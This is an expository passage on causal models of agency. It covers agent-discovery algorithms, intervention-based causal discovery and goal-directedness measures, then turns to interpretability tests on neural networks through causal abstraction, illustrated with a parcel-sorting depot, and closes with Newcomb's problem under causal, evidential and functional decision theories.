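
### Labelling decisions and utilities

The mouse's rule responds to both the ice and the cheese, but the mouse wants only the cheese. To detect this difference, the algorithm runs two more tests on every arrow between mechanism variables. Take an arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V:

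1. Cut W off from its effects. Does V's mechanism still respond to W's?
2. Cut V off from its effects. Does V's mechanism stop responding to W's?

If both answers are yes, the arrow is terminal. The agent has to know about these cuts, so they are mechanism interventions.

The arrow from Placement to Rule passes the first test because Meal has no effects in this model. For the second test, suppose a coin toss determines the mouse's position whatever the mouse chooses. The mouse then has no reason to respond when the cheese moves, so the arrow is terminal. The arrow from Ice to Rule fails the first test. If a coin toss determines whether the mouse is fed, its position no longer matters, and neither does the ice.

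A second algorithm uses these arrows to label the variables. A variable is a decision if a terminal arrow points to its mechanism, and a utility if a terminal arrow leaves its mechanism. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent, and all other variables are chance variables. In the mouse example, Choice is a decision, Meal is a utility and Position is a chance variable.

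Kenton and colleagues prove that the two algorithms together recover the true decisions, utilities and agents under five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and utilities belongs to one agent and contains at least one of each.
- Agents choose optimally after every mechanism intervention.
- Agents break ties in a fixed order, so they never change their rule without a reason.
- Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
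- Interventions can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its parents.

A third algorithm converts a graph of decisions and utilities back into one with mechanism variables. Two further theorems show that, under the same assumptions, converting in one direction and then the other returns the original graph. If the original is a mechanism graph, this also requires every mechanism with an incoming arrow to have a terminal incoming arrow.

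The fourth assumption nearly restates the definition of an agent. The theorem therefore shows that experiments can find the agents in a world where only agents adapt this way. It is not evidence that everything that adapts this way is an agent.

The first assumption excludes some common situations. If a robot helps a person and both have the same utility, the algorithm merges them into one agent. It also fails if an agent can influence its own payoff only through another agent's reaction. In that case it labels the first agent's decision and utility as chance variables.

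One of the paper's applications shows why the arrows between mechanisms matter. Kenton and colleagues conclude that a content recommender could influence people in a goal-directed way if it maximises the clicks predicted by a model of the user and that model is trained on past clicks. The way people's opinions respond to recommendations then affects the model, and through it the recommender's rule. Earlier work had proposed maximising predicted clicks and had concluded, from a graph without mechanism variables, that the recommender had no incentive to change the user's opinions.

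### Why experiments do not need faithfulness

PC lost the link between the lamp and the watchman's log because the lamp has only one possible state at any given river level. Leave-one-out discovery creates the missing combinations. The table shows the chance that the log says "on" when someone sets both the gauge and the lamp:

| Gauge | Lamp | If the watchman reads the lamp | If he reads the gauge |
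|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0 | On | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | Off | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | On | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first and last rows occur naturally and are the same whichever instrument the watchman reads. The middle two occur only when someone intervenes, and either one is enough to tell the two explanations apart.

Kenton and colleagues describe their graphs as "faithful by construction". They draw an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the second variable's equation depends on the first. The experiments test for that dependence directly, so variables that happen to be independent in undisturbed data don't affect the graph.

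This also protects the procedure from numerical coincidences. The mouse should go right if both probabilities in the first table are above one half or both are below it, which is the same pattern as two coins and whether they match. If an experimenter set up many cages, tossing one fair coin for the ice and another for the cheese, PC would delete both arrows into Rule, just as it deleted the links between the coins and their match. Leave-one-out discovery finds both arrows because it varies the cheese while holding the ice fixed, and vice versa.

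### Intervention-only discovery

Nyberg and Korb (2022) note that objections to faithfulness often concern programs restricted to observational data, and that adding interventions may reduce the problem. In *Relaxing Faithfulness with Intervention-Only Causal Discovery*, Mazaheri, Zhang and Uhler (2026) give a method that finds the whole graph from interventions. The number of experiments grows only with the square of the number of variables. They assume that there are no hidden common causes and that each variable has one available intervention, such as knocking out a gene, which cuts the variable off from its causes.

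The method assumes intervention-immediacy faithfulness instead of ordinary faithfulness. If holding some variables fixed leaves the direct arrow as the only route from A to C, then intervening on A must change the distribution of C. If several routes remain, their effects may cancel.

In their example, gene A affects gene C both directly and through gene B, and the two effects cancel.

1. It intervenes on each gene alone. Knocking out A changes B but not C, and knocking out B changes C.
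2. It adds an arrow from each gene to every gene it can reach through a chain of arrows. This adds A → C.
3. It tests each arrow while fixing the target's other possible causes. With B knocked out, knocking out A does change C, so the arrow from A to C stays.

Mazaheri and colleagues prove that this recovers the true graph if one can intervene on all but one of the variables at once. Fewer simultaneous interventions are enough if they can block every indirect route between variables that have no direct link. Otherwise, the output may contain extra arrows.

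The experiments used 30 simulated graphs with ten variables and about 25 links each. When interventions could set any number of variables and shifted each by ten standard deviations of the noise, the method's output differed from the true graph by about four links. When causal effects cancelled, two methods that rely on independence tests had errors of about 15 to 19 links, while the new method recovered most of the structure. With shifts of only one standard deviation, the new method had no clear advantage.

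The method is designed to handle effects that cancel out, and its assumption can fail when relations are exact. In the river example, suppose the only intervention on the gauge sets it to 3, and the only one on the lamp switches it on. Once the gauge reads 3, the lamp is already on, so switching it on changes nothing. If the algorithm tests the arrow from lamp to log first, it deletes this arrow and keeps the one from gauge to log, even though the watchman reads the lamp. If the intervention switches the lamp off instead, the algorithm finds the correct graph. So the method can handle exact relations only if the interventions break them. Leave-one-out discovery avoids this problem by trying every value.

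### Variables that nobody can set separately

Both methods require that someone can set each variable separately, which is impossible for body mass index. A person who is 1.80 metres tall and weighs 81 kilograms has a BMI of 25. No experiment can raise this person's BMI to 30 without changing their height or weight.

An experimenter also can't change height while fixing weight and BMI, or change weight while fixing height and BMI. If the experimenter skips these impossible combinations, leave-one-out discovery has nothing to compare, so it draws no arrow from height, weight or BMI to wear on the knees. PC made the same mistake with the watchman's log.

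Kenton and colleagues advise modellers to avoid such sets by choosing variables that are "logically independent", meaning that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. This is sensible, but it requires someone to recognise definitional relations before the search begins.

The doctor who refers patients to a dietitian is an easier case, because BMI is printed on the chart. The clinic could print 30 on the chart of someone whose true BMI is 25 and see whether the doctor refers them. This experiment changes the printed number, which is physically separate from the patient's BMI but normally matches it, whereas a knee has no equivalent of the printed number.

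A mean and its terms raise the same difficulty. An experimenter can swap one set of terms for another with the same mean, as with the amplifier's total gain, to check whether an outcome depends on the terms only through their mean. But no experiment can show that the mean, rather than the terms, is the cause. There may be nothing further to discover, because the mean is not a separate thing that could act on its own. By contrast, the lamp and the gauge are separate things, so there is an answer to which one the watchman reads.

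The problem also affects models of agents, because a utility can be a definitional variable. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, describe two agents, one who wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and one who wants as few as possible. If the graph had a separate utility variable for each agent, the number of bicycles would determine both by definition, and nobody could change one without changing the other. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore treat a utility as a function of the variables in the graph, not as a variable of its own. The mouse example avoids the problem because its utility variable records whether the mouse got the cheese.

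### The thermostat and its designers

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. An ordinary thermostat would still turn it on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues don't count the thermostat as an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. For the same reason, they count the training process of a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

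The two verdicts come from different experiments. Rewiring the heater after the thermostat is installed tests only the thermostat, while rewiring it before the thermostat is designed also tests the designers. The definition doesn't specify which experiment to run. Kenton and colleagues argue that the creation process is often the relevant one, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

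In the comments on Kenton and colleagues' LessWrong post *Discovering Agents*, a reader asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy. The reply was that humans would have had different reflexes if they had evolved in a different world, so a reflex results from a decision by evolution. The reply also suggested a narrower class of "proper agents", which can adapt without being redesigned or evolving again. This class would include humans but probably not ants. It is closer to what people ordinarily mean by "agent", though the reply described the idea as only half developed.

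### Which variables the model contains

A variable can be a decision in one model and a utility in another. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer that someone builds from it, and whether its readings are correct:

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | Blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | Thermometer | Correctness |
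| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

The thermometer is a chance variable in the first model, a decision in the second and a utility in the third, and each label makes sense given the other variables in that model. Similarly, if the mouse's model left out Meal, the algorithm would label the mouse's position a utility, meaning something the mouse values for its own sake. The algorithm can therefore find the first measured variable that adapts, but someone may have made the real decision earlier.

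The number of agents can also change with the model's level of detail. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, an actor chooses actions and a critic predicts the reward of each one. The algorithm identifies both as agents. The actor's utility is the predicted reward, and the critic's is the accuracy of its predictions. Neither has the reward itself as its utility, although the system as a whole seems to pursue it. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a coarser model, with one agent that maximises reward, was also accurate. Jørgensen and colleagues later proved that, for a single decision, the coarser model is a valid causal abstraction of the detailed one.

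The division into mechanism and object-level variables is a further choice, and MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) object in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* that Kenton and colleagues never define it. Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt worked on both papers. In the 2024 paper's version of the mouse example, the mouse senses which side the cheese is on and goes towards it. The paper points out that essentially the same causal model can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the algorithm finds an agent only in the version that has them.

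Roman Leventov raised a related objection in the comments on the LessWrong post. People can change their whole policy after a single event, so object-level variables may affect mechanism variables, which the model does not allow. One could reply that such a person follows one more complicated rule that accounts for the event. But then the mouse's response to moved cheese could also be part of one fixed rule, and the algorithm would have no change of rule to detect.

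An appendix to the original paper offers a partial answer. In a repeated game, a mechanism is whatever stays the same within a round and can change between rounds. This divides the variables naturally for a mouse in a series of trials, but it doesn't help much with a decision that someone makes only once.

Another reader thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to do it. When someone else asked about the cost of the experiments, Everitt replied that the work's main value was conceptual, and that whether practical algorithms existed was "almost irrelevant". That is a reasonable defence of the definition, but the name "discovery algorithm" suggests something more practical.

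### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure that needs no mechanism variables and gives a degree instead of a yes or no. It is called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), and it asks how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a given goal predicts its behaviour. The calculation has three steps:

1. Choose a decision variable and a utility function that the decision might serve.
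2. For each level of success that is possible, find the most random behaviour that achieves it. This gives a range of predictions, from clumsy to expert.
3. Take the prediction that fits the actual behaviour best, and subtract the score of a prediction that treats all actions as equally likely.

Suppose the mouse can sense the cheese and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction assigns this an 80% chance, and its average log probability is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. A uniform guess gives ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, about 0.19, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for a mouse that always goes towards the cheese. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is equally easy to predict from the same utility function.

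In a simulated grid world, MacDermott and colleagues measured how goal-directed the best policy was as they enlarged the goal from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 to 18.9. More policies do well when the goal is easy to reach, so success is weaker evidence that a system is trying to reach it.

Unlike leave-one-out discovery, MEG cannot detect when a system is optimal by accident. In the original cage, where the cheese is usually on the right, a clockwork mouse that always goes right would score 0.69, the same as a real mouse that has learned where the cheese is. Moving the cheese would reveal the difference between them. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG depends on the conditions of observation, and suggest that interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues might separate true goals from spurious ones.

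MEG also depends on the choice of variables. With a flexible enough class of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so one has to measure goal-directedness towards other variables.

Jørgensen and colleagues found a similar loophole in definitions based on optimal choice. If a system's utility is constant, everything it could do is optimal, so any variable counts as an agent. They closed it by calling an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes between at least two settings of the other mechanisms. Of the two mice, only the real one meets this requirement.

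They also prove a limit on how agents can emerge from simpler parts. Suppose a coarse model combines several detailed variables into one decision, and none of those variables' mechanisms responds to any other mechanism. If the coarse model keeps all the detail about its inputs, and every coarse intervention corresponds to a detailed one, then the combined decision cannot be a non-trivial agent.

One test simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, had the citizens vote on how much to pollute, and then changed their preferences. When countries used median voting, a model that treated each country as a single agent predicted the new pollution levels with 89% less error than a forecast of no change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the model's error was 9% higher than the forecast's. Whether it helps to treat a country as an agent therefore depends on how the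 country makes decisions.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that factored spaces might be a more natural setting for their theory, since these allow both mechanisms that depend on one another and descriptions at several levels of detail. They leave translating the theory into factored spaces to future work.

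## A trained network with a fixed policy: decision, computation or environment?

A parcel depot loads two trucks, one going north and one going south. A camera photographs each parcel's label, and a trained neural network uses the photograph to set a gate on the conveyor belt. Its training is over, so it responds to a given photograph in the same way every time. Four variables describe each parcel:

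- S, the observation, is 1 if the label has a northern address and 0 if it has a southern one.
- H stands for the values inside the network as it processes the photograph.
- A, the action, is 1 if the network sets the gate to north and 0 if it sets it to south.
- O, the outcome, is 1 if the parcel ends up on the north truck and 0 if it ends up on the south truck.

Half the labels are northern and the network never misreads one, so A always equals S. O matches both for 90% of parcels. The truck could depend on the network's action, on a step in the computation that produces it, or only on the label, which is part of the environment.

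### Two depots with the same records

In one depot, the gate steers the parcels, and jams send 10% of them the wrong way. In another, the gate still moves, but all the parcels slide onto the same table, where a worker reads each label and picks the wrong truck 10% of the time. The gate's position always matches the label, so both depots produce the same records. As with the watchman, who might have read either the lamp or the gauge, no one can tell the depots apart by analyzing those records.

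The two cases differ when someone forces the gate to point north for every parcel. If the gate steers the parcels, 90% of them then end up on the north truck, but if the worker loads them, the share stays at 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 50%.

Estimating an action's effect from records normally requires positivity, the condition that every action has some chance of being taken in every state that occurs. A fixed policy violates this condition, so the records lack the combinations of label and gate needed to estimate the gate's effect.

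The records do limit the answer. Let q be the chance that a southern parcel ends up on the north truck when the gate points north. Forcing the gate north then puts a share of 0.45 + 0.5q on the north truck. No southern parcel has ever gone through with the gate pointing north, so q could be anything from 0 to 1 and the share anything from 45% to 95%, however many more parcels are sorted the same way.

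### What random actions add

Suppose the operators override the network for 5% of parcels and set the gate by coin toss. Reinforcement learning systems often take random actions like this during training, which is called exploration. Of 1,000 parcels, about 50 get a coin toss, and for about 25 of those the gate disagrees with the label. If the gate determines where parcels go, 22 or 23 of the 25 will follow the gate. If the worker does the loading, about as many will follow the label. Five such parcels would usually be enough to tell which is true, because the majority of five would support the wrong explanation less than 1% of the time.

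Random actions also fix the problem for PC, because all the combinations now occur. With enough data, PC links the truck only to the gate in one depot and only to the label in the other.

Detecting smaller effects takes more data. If pointing the gate north raised a southern parcel's chance of reaching the north truck only from 10% to 20%, a standard test would need about 2,800 parcels to have a 50% chance of detecting the effect. Rare states are even harder to study. If one label in 10,000 has a foreign address, the gate's setting will differ from the network's usual choice for such a label about once in 400,000 parcels. Exploration is also a poor way to study long plans. If a parcel passed ten gates, random settings would reverse all ten with a probability of about 10⁻¹⁶.

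Some systems have randomness of their own. Suppose a language model reads the label and answers "north" or "south". It gives each possible next word a score and converts the scores into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the word with the highest score, so the answer is an exact function of the prompt. Sampling draws a word at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the probabilities favour high scores. If the two scores differ by 4, the less likely word has a probability of 1.8% at temperature 1 and 0.03% at temperature 0.5. In 1,000 parcels, it would appear about 18 times at temperature 1 and probably not at all at 0.5. Some systems also discard unlikely words before sampling, which makes their probability exactly zero, as in greedy decoding.

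Sampling works as an experiment only among parcels with the same prompt, because differences between prompts can affect both the model and the worker. A smudged label, for example, makes both answers likely and may also confuse the worker. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, sampling varies the reasoning, but the reasoning may almost always determine the answer. We then cannot tell from the records whether someone who reads both is responding to the reasoning or to the answer.

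It also matters where the randomness enters. Suppose one of the values in H is the network's preferred direction, and a screen above the table displays it. In a third depot, the worker loads parcels by looking at the screen. The coin tosses change the gate but not the screen, which still agrees with the label every time. Exploration at the gate therefore can't show whether the worker reads the screen or the label. For that, someone has to change the preferred direction inside the network:

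| What the truck depends on | Share going north if someone forces the gate north | Share going north if someone forces the preferred direction north |
|---|---|---|
| Gate (decision) | 90% | 90% |
| Screen (computation) | 50% | 90% |
| Label (environment) | 50% | 50% |

### Structural time and exact copies

Factored spaces represent the records of all three depots with a single model. The factor L is the direction on the label, D is the other details of the photograph, such as the lighting and the handwriting, and M is whether the parcel goes to the wrong truck. The whole photograph has the history {L, D}. The preferred direction and the gate both have the history {L}, and the truck has the history {L, M}.

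In structural time, which orders variables by whether one history contains another, the gate setting is therefore strictly earlier than the photograph, even though the network computes the gate setting from the photograph. This order is less strange under an interpretation from Garrabrant and colleagues. If the factors became known one after another, an earlier variable would always be settled before a later one or at the same time. The gate setting is settled once the direction on the label is known, even if the lighting isn't. With any choice of factors, a deterministic action is no later in structural time than the observation it depends on.

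Exploration restores the expected order between label and action. It adds a factor R, which determines whether a coin toss replaces the network's choice and how the coin lands. The gate's history becomes {L, R}, so the label is strictly earlier than the gate. The truck's history is {L, R, M} if the gate steers it and {L, M} if not. The gate therefore comes before the truck in the one depot where it steers the truck, and neither comes before the other in the rest.

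But R does not separate the preferred direction from the label, because the two are information-equivalent and so simultaneous in every model. This problem is widespread inside neural networks. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a transformer, the usual design for language models, almost surely keeps all the information in its input at every layer, at least before training and ignoring rounding. The prompt and the internal state at each layer are then information-equivalent. They are all simultaneous in structural time, so structural time cannot identify the layer at which the network arrives at an answer.

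Garrabrant regards this as correct, because a variable is only its information. In the AXRP interview, Garrabrant called this view "variable non-realism" and was unsure whether it or the treatment of exact relations was the deeper disagreement with Pearl. One defense of the view is that the alternative adds nothing useful. If the gate can never disagree with the label, then asking what would happen if it did is asking about an impossible situation, and nobody needs the answer. If someone can override the gate, the model should include a factor for the override, and the gate and the label are then different variables.

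This is consistent, but it leaves anyone who has to decide whether to override the gate without the forecast they need. That forecast is 90% in one depot and 50% in another, and a model built from past records gives no reason to prefer either figure. Adding a factor for the override, like the one for the lamp's manual switch, makes it possible to state the two hypotheses but not to choose between them.

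### Swapping values inside a network

Researchers can read and change every internal value of an artificial network. In the standard experiment, called an interchange intervention, they run the network on one input, replace some of its internal values with those it has on another input, and let it finish.

Suppose a network adds two-digit numbers. For 38 + 25, the units add to 13, so a one carries to the tens, and the answer is 63. For 12 + 14, nothing carries. If some internal value represents the carry, copying it from the network's run on the second sum into its run on the first should change the answer from 63 to 53.

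Causal abstraction, the theory used earlier to relate an amplifier to its transistors, turns this into a general test. The network is the detailed model, a proposed algorithm is the coarse model, and a map assigns the network's internal values to the algorithm's steps. The algorithm passes if swaps in the network always have the same results as the corresponding swaps in the algorithm. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) proposes the theory as a common language for research on how networks work internally, partly to guard against "just-so" stories about them.

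*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses causal abstraction to define what it means for a system to carry out a computation. One of its examples is a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second, and compares the results.

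In a small network they wrote by hand, two units compare the first pair. One computes x₁ − x₂ and the other x₂ − x₁, and each replaces negative results with zero. The two units are equal exactly when the objects match, so together they represent the result of the first check. Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger and others had earlier studied a network trained on this task and could not find any group of units that represented one of the checks. They found the algorithm only after rotating the space of internal values, so that each new coordinate was a weighted sum of many units.

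A rotation is a translation, meaning a one-to-one recoding of the internal values. Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements an algorithm if the algorithm passes the test after some translation from a permitted class, so the result depends on the class. They illustrate the danger with a circuit that has two internal variables. The first records whether the first pair matches, and the second computes the final answer directly from all four objects. The output depends only on the second variable, so the circuit never uses the first. Yet under one translation, the circuit appears to check each pair and then compare the results. Forcing the result of the first check in this translated circuit requires rewriting how the original circuit computes its second variable.

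They also adopt three conditions for an internal value to represent something: the value carries information about that thing, the system uses this information, and the value can be wrong. A purely informational view omits the second condition. In the depot example, the photograph, the gate and many internal values all carry information about the direction on the label, but the worker may use only one of them.

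### Maps that fit any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues prove that if every one-to-one translation is allowed, almost any algorithm for a task passes the test for almost any network that solves the task. The theorem also assumes that one could list the possible inputs, that every layer keeps all the information in the input and can lead to every output, and that the network has enough units in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

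The reason resembles the problem with the gate. A swap combines internal values from two different inputs, and most such combinations never occur when the network runs normally. The network's ordinary behaviour therefore does not constrain how a map treats them, and a sufficiently flexible map can match each combination with some internal state that happens to produce the algorithm's answer.

Their experiments show that computers can find such maps in practice. On the task with two pairs, they compared rotations with more flexible, non-linear maps in a small three-layer network. With rotations, the match between network and algorithm was much worse in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the results of the checks are easier to find earlier in the network. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer. Even in untrained networks with random weights, the most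 flexible map correctly predicted the results of more than 80% of swaps, compared with about half for guessing.

They then tested language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is Juana. The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched it almost perfectly to models with random weights. In the largest model, the maps did so at every stage of training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, so it does not cover the matches found in models that had not yet learned it.

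One reply is that such a map has memorised its examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it failed. This is a good reason to require that a map work on new kinds of input, and Geiger and colleagues likewise argue that questions about implementation are best explored alongside generalization and prediction. But the reply is incomplete, because the maps did work on new sentences with familiar names, and a researcher who had tested only those sentences would have found the algorithm in a network with random weights.

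Another reply is to allow only linear maps. Their match with the largest language model improved roughly in step with the model's performance, as one would hope. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively convincing but say they cannot justify it formally. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant information linearly. Otherwise, researchers have to weigh a map's accuracy against its complexity, and there is no agreed rule for doing so.

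### Control without use

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that linear maps can mislead too. In its example, a language model chooses "is" or "are" according to whether the subject is singular or plural. An added unit records whether the subject is male or female but connects to nothing later in the model, so the model behaves exactly as before. But a linear map can combine this unit with the direction in the model's internal space that controls the verb. Swapping the combined value between "the man" and "the woman" then changes "is" to "are", as if the model chose its verbs by gender.

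They call such a combination a parasite feature. It needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the model need not connect the two. They prove that a suitable linear map exists whenever the separation is clear enough. In a language model with a billion parameters, they found a map that made the absurd rule about gender and verbs appear to hold.

The same thing happened with a more plausible hypothesis. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and other researchers had proposed that it might represent the carry as a separate value. Rotations had failed to find such a value. A slightly more flexible linear map found one, and swapping it changed the tens digit as predicted. But the model hardly needed this value to add. When Sutter and colleagues deleted the two dimensions that the map used, accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while deleting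 two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%.

They acknowledge that this is strong evidence but not proof, because language models can compensate for missing parts. A model might normally use the value and fall back on another method when it is removed.

So finding an internal value that moves the depot's gate is not enough to locate the network's choice. One direction might separate northern from southern labels while another, unrelated direction moves the gate. Deleting the value and testing the map on labels unlike those used to find it are useful further checks. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the related theoretical point that agreement between two models under matching interventions does not by itself show where the detailed model represents each variable of the coarse one. That also requires assigning a separate block of the detailed model to each variable.

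The screen is an easier case because it displays one known number. An experimenter can change that number and see which truck the worker picks, without any theory of how the network computed it.

### Why the frozen network is usually not the agent

Suppose an electrician reverses the gate's wiring, so that "north" sends parcels south. In the depot where the gate steers parcels, the trained network keeps setting the gate as before, and 90% of parcels end up on the wrong truck. If the electrician had reversed the wiring before training, and training rewarded the network for getting parcels onto the right truck, the network would have learned to set the gate the other way.

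Kenton and colleagues' definition requires an agent to adapt to changes in the wiring, so they generally don't count a frozen policy as an agent. After training, no such change can affect the network's decision rule, so their algorithm labels the gate setting a chance variable, like the weather. If the model includes the training process, the rule does respond to these changes, and the algorithm labels the gate setting a decision.

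Retraining can also distinguish the depots. In a depot where the worker reads the label, the wiring doesn't affect where parcels go, so training doesn't favor a change in the network's rule.

The missing combinations are also a problem for MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, which doesn't require retraining and depends on how well a goal predicts the system's behaviour. Suppose the goal is to get each parcel onto the truck that matches its label. If the gate steers the parcels, this goal predicts every setting of the gate, and the network gets the maximum score of 0.69. If the worker reads the label, every setting serves the goal equally well, so the goal predicts nothing and the score is 0. The same records can give either score, because the calculation depends on what the gate does and the records don't show this.

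The word "generally" allows exceptions, and language models may be one. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents because people usually adapt when they learn that their actions have different consequences, and they note that it is easy to tell people about such changes. If a user writes in the prompt that someone has reversed the gate, a capable language model will also adapt, answering "south" for a northern label even though its weights are fixed. In this respect it is more like a person than a thermostat. Whether the definition makes it an agent depends on how one models the message. If the message is part of the observation S, the model follows one fixed rule that covers both kinds of wiring. If the rule describes only how the model responds to labels, the message has changed the rule, and the gate setting is a decision.

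## Two calculators and Newcomb's problem: one computation in several places

Suppose two depots install copies of the same trained network, and both cameras photograph the same label. The two gates will move the same way, although neither affects the other. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) studies this kind of dependence with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune, both set to multiply 678 by 987.

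Someone has heard from a reliable source that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, but hasn't worked out which. They give each display a 50% chance of showing 669,186 and are almost certain that the displays will match. They might pay $1 for a bet that returns $10 if the Mongolian display shows 669,186, or for one that returns $10 if the Neptunian display shows 669,168. But they wouldn't pay ten cents for a bet that returns $100 if both happen.

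An ordinary causal graph might trace both machines to one factory:

- Factory → Mongolian calculator → Mongolian display
- Factory → Neptunian calculator → Neptunian display

Now suppose this person inspects both machines completely before the displays light up. Knowing the state of the machines blocks the only path between the displays, so the graph implies that the displays are independent and that both show 669,186 with probability 0.25. The sensible probability is about 0.5, so this person's beliefs violate the Markov condition.

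Yudkowsky solves this by adding a node for the result of the multiplication, with an arrow to each display. Nobody can observe this node directly, but anyone who sees one display, or does the multiplication on paper, can predict the other display. The node represents uncertainty about what follows from a person's existing beliefs, and someone who knew every logical consequence of their beliefs would not need it. Yudkowsky doesn't claim that a number somewhere in space acts on the machines. Dice differ from the calculators in that someone who has completely inspected a die and how it is thrown can learn nothing more about the roll from a distant event.

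### Newcomb's problem in two graphs

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem about such dependence. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1 million or nothing. A person may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor who has been right in 99% of past cases has already put $1 million in the opaque box if they predicted that the person would take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

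Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, begin with a physical graph:

- Predisposition → Act → Payoff
- Predisposition → Prediction → Opaque box → Payoff

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by intervening on it, which cuts the arrow from predisposition to act. The chance that the opaque box is full is then the same for both acts, so taking both boxes always adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory instead conditions on the act. Someone who takes one box can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, while someone who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

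Functional decision theory treats the person's decision procedure as a mathematical function and replaces the predisposition with a node for that function's output. The predictor relies on an accurate model of the same function, so the node has arrows to both the act and the prediction, and intervening on it changes both. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both, so the theory recommends taking one box.

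The two graphs have the same shape, so no one could distinguish them using records of past games. They differ for an observer who knows the person's physical state but can't work out what the person will do. In Yudkowsky's version, the person is Andy, a mind that runs on a computer. The predictor copies Andy at 7 a.m. and runs the copy to see which boxes it takes, and Andy chooses at 8 a.m. Even after inspecting Andy's complete state at 7 a.m., such an observer can still learn what Andy will do from the copy's choice, just as they could learn one calculator's result from the other's display. Unlike the physical graph, the graph with a computation node allows this.

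In functional decision theory, not every common cause is a computation. In another standard problem, a lesion makes people enjoy smoking and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. This is also a fork, but the lesion doesn't model anyone's decision procedure. A different output from the procedure would change whether the person smokes but not whether they get cancer, so under the theory the person should smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares call dependence on a shared function "subjunctive dependence". In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) explain that the results are identical for logical rather than causal reasons.

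Two forks with the same statistics can therefore require opposite choices, and the modeler needs some other source of information to tell them apart. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no method for inferring subjunctive dependence from observation and experiment, and call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

### Decision theories as operations on one graph

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, compare these theories using mechanism variables like the mouse's decision rule. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, the agent's rule has one arrow to the decision and another to the mechanism that produces the prediction. The theories differ in what they do to this graph:

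- Evidential decision theory conditions on the decision and on whatever the agent has observed.
- Causal decision theory intervenes on the decision and conditions on the observations.
- Functional decision theory intervenes on the rule and does not condition on the observations.

The last feature, known as updatelessness, matters when both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the second box if it predicts that the agent, seeing that box full, would leave the $1,000 behind. An agent who would take both boxes usually finds the second one empty and averages $11,000. An agent who would take only the second box when it is full averages $990,010, including the rare cases where the box is empty and the agent takes the $1,000.

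Causal, evidential and functional theories can each be updateless or not, which makes six theories. A third problem that separates them further is a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code. Each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Theory | Newcomb | Both boxes transparent | Identical twin |
|---|---|---|---|
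| Evidential | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes | Defect |
| Functional, with updating | One box | Two boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

The last two rows differ only for the twins. In both versions of Newcomb's problem, the prediction physically depends on the agent's rule, so an ordinary intervention on the rule is enough and the graph needs no computation node. With the twins, the result depends on what changing the rule means. Changing how the code compiles on one machine doesn't affect the twin, but changing what the code compiles to everywhere does. MacDermott and colleagues call a graph that represents the second kind of change logical-causal.

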